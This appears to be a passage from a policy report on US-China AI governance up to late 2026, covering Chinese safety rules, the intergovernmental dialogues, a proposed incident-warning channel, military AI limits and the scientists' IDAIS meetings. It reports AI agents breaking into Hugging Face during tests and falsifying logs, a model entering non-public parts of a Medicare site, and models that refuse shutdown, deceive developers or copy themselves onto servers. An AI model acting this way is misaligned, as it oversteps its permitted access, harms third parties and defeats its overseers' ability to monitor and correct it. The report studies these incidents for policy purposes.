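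Even so, their advice is still reasonably sound. They recommended that the governments discuss which national-security risks to test for and how to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and leave ordinary product safety to separate talks on technical standards. A repeat of the study today would probably rate dangerous capabilities closer to "strong", because version 3.0 of the Chinese framework says far more about deception and refused shutdowns than the 2024 documents did.

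### Whether Chinese safety rules are really about political control

A Western official might dismiss all this because Beijing uses the word "safety" for censorship, and there is good evidence that it does. Sheehan and Singer, who take China's safety work seriously, write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of the country's binding AI rules. When the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI in September 2026, he put threats to political security and ideology first and cyberattack second, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Framework 3.0 also counts other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk.

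Treating danger as a kind of bad content also affects the tests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state think tank had classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. A test designed this way checks whether a model says something forbidden, not whether it would help somebody build a weapon that they could not have built with a search engine. In 2024 TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft of its safety standard for generative AI, then removed the mention from a later draft.

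But some of the guidance has no obvious political use. A model that disables its own shutdown script is as much of a problem for a Chinese hospital as for an American one, and the advice to keep weapons data out of training would make sense in any country. The party does have its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls, because the party couldn't control it either. This hardly matters for an agreement, since two governments can both want AI systems that can be shut down even if they disagree about who should have the power to do it.

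The objection is therefore mostly right about China's binding rules but mostly wrong about its newer guidance. The results so far are consistent with this. China's rules on generative AI had been in force for nearly three years when CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would build working exploits. The mandatory standard for AI agents will be a better test of Beijing's intentions than another edition of the framework, because it could require companies to show they can stop a misbehaving system. If the final text deals mainly with the content agents produce, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

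## Talks between the governments, 2023 to 2026

China and California can regulate AI developers on their own, but warnings about AI accidents and limits on military AI require cooperation between the American and Chinese governments. From November 2023 to early December 2026, officials from the two countries held only two confirmed sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Most of what the two countries have agreed about AI came from meetings between their presidents.

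### Geneva and the gap that followed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. Officials took six months to arrange the first session, which lasted one day.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two teams that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, and the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator attended in support.

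According to Geopolitechs, the governments also wanted different things from the talks. Beijing saw them as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. These aims are compatible in principle, but they made for an awkward meeting. A government that mainly wants better relations will raise whatever is damaging them, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another session.

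The two governments held no further sessions under Biden. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The gap probably had several causes. The Geneva session had produced nothing that needed following up, and the talks had no fixed schedule to keep them going. Six months after Geneva, Americans elected Donald Trump, whose administration had little reason to revive one of Biden's projects and spent much of 2025 in a dispute with China over chips and minerals.

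### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their one specific agreement on AI, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

Neither side gave up much by making the statement. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. But a country that fears a surprise attack has some reason to automate its retaliation, in case its leaders die before they can order it. It also has reason to worry that its rival will do so. A shared promise to keep humans in control may ease that worry a little, although neither government can inspect the other's command system to check whether it is keeping the promise.

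The wording also covers only the final decision. Militaries can use AI much earlier in the process, to sort satellite images or to judge whether a radar signal is a missile. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system still controls the decision under the Lima statement.

### Restarting the talks under Trump

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The summit led to few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). One result was an agreement between the governments to hold talks on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*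 (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

The agreement included no public date or agenda, so its value was hard to judge. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in US-China technology relations discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. In July, Reuters reported that the first session would be in September, before Xi's planned visit to Washington (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

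According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because the Trump administration feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the conference, so it can at most have made Washington keener. Asia Times also expected the protection of intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda. This suggests a more ordinary motive, since American companies had since February been accusing Chinese ones of copying their models.

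### New York, September 2026

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

Bessent had told Axios a few days earlier that he wanted to discuss how to avoid shared risks, and that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Including open-weight models was sensible, since China's leading developers release so many of them. The Chinese news site Guancha, which relayed the Axios report, described a meeting of several hours on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters, so AI got only part of that time.

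The officials have said very little publicly about AI. Xinhua, in a report that China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the economic talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" and added one sentence saying that the two sides had also discussed AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). A person close to the Chinese negotiators gave more detail in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese state media account, saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

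### The complaint about who attends

Critics of the Geneva session complain that Chinese diplomats faced Americans who knew the technology. The list of agencies only partly supports this. The State Department, also a diplomatic agency, helped lead the American team, and the Chinese delegation included the regulator that writes most of the country's AI rules.

The complaint is stronger if it is about who led the delegation. A foreign ministry official can state a position, but probably can't explain how a Chinese laboratory tests a model for dangerous hacking skills, or promise that a regulator will change its tests. A technical official who attends in support is unlikely to improvise in front of the Americans, so a delegation that includes experts can still be unable to hold a technical conversation.

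The leaders of the New York talks were more closely matched in rank, but neither side had obvious technical leadership. An American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer are in charge of China policy. He Lifeng has a similar role in Beijing, and he and Bessent can make trade-offs that a science official could not. However, Xinhua named nobody from the two countries' testing bodies, CAISI and CnAISDA. Senior economic officials can agree that their countries should compare safety tests, but other people will have to carry out the comparison.

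### The two texts of September

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September 2026 for a three-day state visit. The next day he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xi also said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

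The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own text on Saturday. Each has three short sentences on AI. These match closely enough that officials must have drafted them together, though some differences remain.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" it |
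| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The two names caused the most comment. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The State Council's text does not use the term, and Xinhua still wrote "AI" when Xi and Trump met in November. Perhaps Beijing agreed only to let the Americans use their own term, and the White House somewhat overstated that agreement.

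The two texts probably cover the same things despite the different names, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than people. No such system exists, so the American name, taken literally, would exclude every incident so far. Even so, it is a poor start for a dialogue about defining serious incidents that the two sides can't agree on what to call the technology.

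The dates differ slightly. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, and a meeting in December would satisfy neither. The difference in the first row of the table is probably the least important because the English verbs may reflect a translator's choice, although the American version makes the dialogue sound more finished than the Chinese one.

The omissions are more serious. Neither text specifies which agencies will take part, how often they will meet, what either government will do with the views exchanged, or what counts as an incident. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, and neither of the two texts published afterwards is a formal agreement.

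The governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This got less attention than the AI dialogue but could be as useful, since the two militaries could also use these communications after an accident involving AI.

### Plans for a second round

By November both sides had said some of what they wanted from the next meeting. Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of the technology.

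China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and used a Chinese saying about a bright future and a winding road. Its account of his speech gives no specific proposal on AI. Yuyuan Tantian was more specific, and listed three topics that the November talks could take up:

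- which situations count as major risks, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in international discussions of AI, and other countries more of a say

The first topic is the best place to start, because governments can compare definitions without revealing secrets and can't write reporting rules until they have done so. It would also suit the American interest in testing. If both countries agreed on which behaviours are dangerous, their laboratories could test for them separately, without either side handing over a model.

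The third topic will be harder. Trump opposes global regulation, so Washington is unlikely to use a bilateral dialogue to give more countries a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation could be slow, and that California could go first and build some trust. This might avoid some of the difficulty, and California has experience to share because it already regulates frontier developers. But it can't speak for the American military or intelligence agencies, which would hold much of the information about a serious attack.

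Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round, and that officials were preparing for it in person and online through the existing trade talks. A Caixin picture caption on 24 November still described the round as due that month. News searches in English and Chinese found no report that it took place or produced any result.

The meeting may still have taken place, since Xinhua gave the New York session only one sentence. But Bessent had publicly promoted the dialogue only weeks before, and both governments would have had reason to announce a successful round. If the meeting slipped into December, the governments have already missed the only dated commitment in the September texts. That would be a small failure, and trade talks often slip by more, but the AI dialogue has very few other commitments to judge it by.

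### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit on military AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Bessent described the limit in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third perhaps only the launch of a major operation.

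The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement could also apply to civilian AI, such as chatbots. The Foreign Ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The Chinese account is therefore consistent with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it.

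No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA, so the only detailed evidence for it is Bessent's memory of a conversation, which he described in a television interview. He had some reason to emphasize it. Officials had said before the trip that they would not announce a trade deal, and he gave no specifics about what the leaders had said on trade. I see no reason to think that he invented the agreement, but Xi could easily have made a broad remark about human control that Bessent remembered as something more definite.

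### What "major military action" leaves open

Centrum.cz asks whether a commander can approve a whole operation or somebody must confirm each strike. The answer would determine what the agreement means for most of the weapons that armies are now building. The table applies a plain reading of the Lima statement, and of the broadest and narrowest of Bessent's descriptions, to hypothetical cases.

| Case | Lima, 2024: nuclear use | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: launch of a "major military operation" |
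|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| AI starts a large missile attack on an airbase by itself | Not covered | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A commander orders an attack, and the drones then choose their own targets | Not covered | Probably ruled out | Probably allowed |
| A ship's AI shoots down an incoming missile without asking | Not covered | Ruled out | Probably allowed |
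| AI wrongly reports an attack, and a general approves a strike in response | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither president is likely to have meant to rule out the fourth case. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to a missile, and no navy would give up its automatic defences over a remark at a summit. So the broadest reading is probably wrong, and the agreement probably covers only "major" actions, a word neither government has defined.

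The last case is the most worrying because a human is involved throughout. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He said that if the limits are vague, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A rule that only requires a person to approve the decision does not prevent this reliance. If anything, an army that wants both speed and compliance will give that person less time to think.

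Liao also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Developing them would be useful work for the official dialogue. The two sides could discuss hypothetical accidents and say how each would expect the other to react, without having to describe their real weapons.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For most weapons, this may be impossible from outside, because a drone that waits for a human's permission looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for permission.

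The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but much weaker. The 2024 statement covers one decision about one kind of weapon, and both governments put it in writing, so their officials can refer to the same text. In Shenzhen, the leaders may have extended the principle to conventional war, where armies are more tempted to let AI act by itself. That would be a real advance if the two governments wrote it down.

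Trump has given mixed signals about whether he wants international rules on AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. That same week, he promised to oppose global ones. He may have meant that each country should write its own, in which case an agreement on military AI would depend on what each government chose to do at home.

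### Whether talks this thin are worth having

One view is that the two governments can't agree on much more than this. The Heritage Foundation expected further engagement after the Beijing summit to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks, but not to resolve the core conflicts between the two countries. The record since then mostly fits that expectation. Nothing they have agreed on AI would slow either side's development of it or let either look inside the other's laboratories.

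But this view is partly untested, because neither government is publicly known to have proposed anything more ambitious and been refused. If the leaders could discuss AI in Shenzhen despite the new chip rule, their officials can probably compare definitions of a dangerous model.

The other view is that regular contact is an achievement in itself. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Xiao's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Analysts quoted by CBS News valued the September summit for its working groups, which could keep disputes from getting worse. This view is sensible because an official who receives an alarming message can more easily decide whether to believe it if she has met the sender and knows how his government words things.

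But the contact has not been regular. The Geneva and New York sessions were 28 months apart and led by different people, and no third session has yet appeared in the public record. Chinese accounts call the New York session the first AI dialogue, although Geneva came earlier. Probably few officials attended both. The second view is therefore a good argument for holding the talks, but it doesn't yet describe what they have achieved.

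Linking the AI dialogue to trade talks could help or hurt it. China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York talks as the eighth round of economic consultations, so the AI dialogue is now part of an established series of meetings and has the attention of two powerful officials who have other reasons to meet. But a quarrel about tariffs or rare earths could end the AI talks even without a dispute about AI. A separate channel for technical staff would be safer, because it could continue when their superiors were not speaking.

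The next test of that link should come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with planned tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce. As of early December, neither government had publicly promised a result on AI.

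## How a warning about an AI incident would pass between the governments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said minimal safeguards were a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem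 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

A company would first notice that something has gone wrong and report it to its own government. Officials there would decide whether the other country needs to know, and a designated office would send the message. An office in the other country would check that the message is genuine and reply, and then both sides would act. Only some of these steps have rules or institutions so far.

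### Reporting an incident at home

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Several such rules exist.

| Rule | What companies must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours (to a suitable authority) if people are in imminent danger |
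| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents that involve a model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | The provincial internet regulator or, for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

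The European deadlines come from the voluntary code. The Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay". New York's law will require reports within 72 hours.

China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, but its measures deal with network security in general and seem to cover mainly harm to a company's own systems. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital, the measures might not require the developer to report it. California's rule is specific to frontier AI, but developers report to state officials, who can choose whether to pass the report to the federal government. No federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents to Washington.

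The American government is still working out the basics of reporting and responding to AI incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety knowledge from a formal report to a designated authority. Other NIST slides set out plans to update the standard advice on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI systems.

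Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, admit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They argue against waiting for it to mature because setting up a channel will itself take time. Their advice is sensible, but until reporting rules improve, the governments can use the channel to share only what companies choose to tell them.

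### Deciding what is serious enough

The word "incident" can cover very different events. NIST's examples include help with a bioweapon, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and distillation used to train an uncensored copy of a model. The US government already accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, so a channel with a definition this broad could be taken up by existing disputes.

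At talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That leaves each government to decide what counts as a threat. Outside experts have been more specific. Triolo suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Karson and Koh would include sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, but would exclude attacks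 that are clearly the work of a state.

The three tests give different answers in plausible cases:

| Case | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | The IAPS definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into a foreign company and does little damage | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and spread copies of it | Only if an agent breaks in | Not until serious harm follows | Yes |
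| A government uses AI to spy on the other's ministries | Perhaps | Probably not | No |

Triolo's trigger would give the earliest warning but produce the most messages. Chan's would produce fewer, but the warning might not arrive until the hospital had already closed. The governments could use both triggers, with a routine notice between technical staff after an unauthorised break-in and an urgent notice after serious harm. A third level would cover incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to hear about quickly.

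### Who sends the message and who answers

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, argues that in both countries the people with authority are not the ones who understand frontier models. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks but has only a small staff for them. CAISI knows the most about testing models but cannot order a developer to do anything. Its leadership has also been unstable, and in April the White House forced out its new head four days after he started.

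CAISI's Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, does not test models, although some of its members do. China's leaders listen to the internet regulator, the CAC. Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings to reach them quickly because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a post on the party commission that oversees it.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI. The department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notices with other governments around the clock. The Foreign Ministry and the CAC would run the Chinese end, possibly with the CAC in charge so that messages reach technical people sooner. This looks better than leaving the channel with the Treasury and its trade negotiators, who would have little use for urgent technical information such as a list of compromised servers.

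Neither government has explained how the receiving office would know that a message was genuine. Ordinary email would be a poor choice, since the incident might involve an AI system that has broken into networks and falsified records. Staff could instead use a separate line, codes agreed in advance and regular test messages. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a project called CATALINK to build a global communications system that would keep working under strain. A bilateral AI channel could start simpler, but it would need to be just as resilient.

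### What both sides would do next

The first message needs to contain enough information for the other side to protect itself. It might say when the incident began, which systems and internet addresses are involved, and whether the sender has stopped the AI. The recipient could then block the traffic, look for other victims and refrain from retaliating while it checks the information.

The governments have not agreed to any of this. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Karson and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and limit it to communication, so neither government would have to let the other inspect or repair anything. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but if a runaway American agent had copied itself onto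 servers in China, Washington would need Chinese officials to shut those servers down, and the channel could not oblige them to do so.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would write the definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could be especially useful after the first few warnings, which the two sides will probably handle badly.

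### If the July break-in had hit a Chinese company

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long a warning might take. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the main dates. AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

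Suppose the victim had been a large Chinese AI platform that noticed the attack by 16 July. If the damage met China's reporting threshold, the company would have had four hours to tell the provincial regulator. Beijing would then have known that somebody had attacked a Chinese AI company, perhaps from American servers, but not that a test had gone wrong. Washington could not have explained this before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know it. Chinese officials would have had at least four days to draw their own conclusions.

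The wait could easily have been longer. The European code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have ended on 25 July. California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August, 19 days after the victim's disclosure. OpenAI might not even have had to report to California. Because nobody was hurt, the break-in would have been reportable only if the falsified logs met the law's conditions for deception. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could still be disputing whether the incident met those two conditions after the 15 days had passed.

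A channel that let governments ask questions as well as send warnings might have worked faster. On 16 July, Chinese officials could have asked Washington whether the attack looked like any American company's work. Only a few companies run agents capable of it, and an urgent call from the US government would have given OpenAI a reason to check its tests at once. The victim knew about this attack first, but most proposals concentrate on the government whose company caused the incident.

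Fear of punishment could also make companies slower to report incidents. Bessent called the break-in "the responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He is right to hold the company responsible, but a company that expects a penalty may wait to report until it is very sure of its facts. Lighter penalties for companies that report early would help.

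Besides Hugging Face, the victims included a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the site during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but China would have had more reason if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's system.

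### What earlier hotlines achieved

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) notes that the Soviet embassy in Washington had sent its messages home by commercial telegraph, using a messenger to take them to the telegraph office. Leaders used the new line to try to calm the Six Day War and later crises. In 1971 the two countries agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give notice of some missile launches.

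The 1972 naval agreement was more modest and perhaps more relevant. It set rules for American and Soviet ships that encountered each other at sea, and officers from both navies met regularly to review incidents. The United States and China began similar maritime talks in 1998, which Godek and Elmgren use as the model for their AI body. They argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

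The record of US-China crisis lines is worse. The two governments opened a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a military line in 2008. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan. China did not use the military line when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 or when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. It also cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, so regular meetings and a narrow scope do not guarantee that a channel will survive. Even in calm times, a call on the military line requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long for a fast-moving cyber incident.

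But the military line has helped at least once. In 2020, Ruhl notes, American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack and reportedly used the line to reassure them.

Military contacts improved in late 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. A memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. These military channels are the natural route for warnings about a drone that has lost contact with its operators, but they would be a bad choice for most other AI incidents because Beijing tends to cut off military contacts first.

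### Why a government might stay silent

A government may not want to reveal what its companies' models can do, and warning a rival that an agent has broken into a well-defended network reveals that such an agent exists. But the victim will often have learned that from the attack, and the government can describe the effects without explaining how the model was built. Chan thinks cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information of this kind. Few governments, though, would volunteer that an accident had happened inside a laboratory if it had not yet hurt anyone abroad, and a first agreement probably shouldn't require them to.

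Attribution is another difficulty, because a state could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. Karson and Koh would keep disputes about blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts elsewhere. That works less well in the first hours, when it may be unclear who is responsible. The recipient can still benefit without trusting the sender, because it can check whether the addresses in the message match the attack and whether the attack stops when the sender claims to have stopped it. Lying would also make a government's next honest warning less believable.

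False alarms could make governments take the channel less seriously, or cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. A high threshold for sending warnings reduces false alarms, but the channel may then go unused for so long that staff forget how it works. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges in quiet periods to keep staff in practice. Senders could also mark early messages as provisional and correct them later, which would make a mistaken warning less embarrassing.

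The obstacle with the most precedent is the use of silence as pressure. Beijing might ignore the warning channel during a dispute over Taiwan, or demand concessions to keep it open. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same accidents. They see some sign of this in China, where the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi called for AI risk warning and emergency response systems at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

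Washington could also withdraw. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. However, R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes any enforceable limits on American AI, accepts crisis channels because they would not constrain developers. That support might not extend to Ruhl's further idea that each country should notify the other of major training runs.

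An AI warning also differs from the calls that Beijing refused in the past as a way to show anger. Those calls required a conversation, but a written warning with a list of compromised servers is useful to the country that receives it even if its officials never reply. Beijing would have little to gain by leaving it unread, although it could still refuse to send its own warnings.

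## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Between October 2023 and April 2026, senior Chinese and Western scientists met five times in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Over a slightly longer period, their governments held only two confirmed sessions on AI. The scientists also put much more in writing, including lists of things that no AI system should be able to do and suggestions for how governments could enforce those limits. But the scientists can't carry out these proposals themselves, and it is hard to show that officials acted on their advice.

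### How an unofficial dialogue works

Four people started IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, organised the first meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the others, each with at least one partner institution. The partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of AI, which could probably reach officials and executives whom a small foreign non-profit could not. Public accounts of the meetings name the partners but not what each paid.

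Most of the guests are computer scientists, and the others include governance scholars, former officials and company staff. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

Unofficial talks often follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Beijing research group Concordia AI and five partners used this rule for a workshop on AI crises in July 2025. IDAIS publishes its statements and the names of their signatories, but not who argued for what.

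At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day comparing research plans and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers presumably brought a draft, since two dozen people could hardly write such a statement from nothing in a day.

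IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, and the versions don't always match. The English text of the 2026 London statement says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. No recommendation depends on these figures, but a similar error in a threshold set by an actual agreement could cause a serious dispute.

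### Oxford and Beijing: the first red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The 19 signatories of the meeting's statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), said that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

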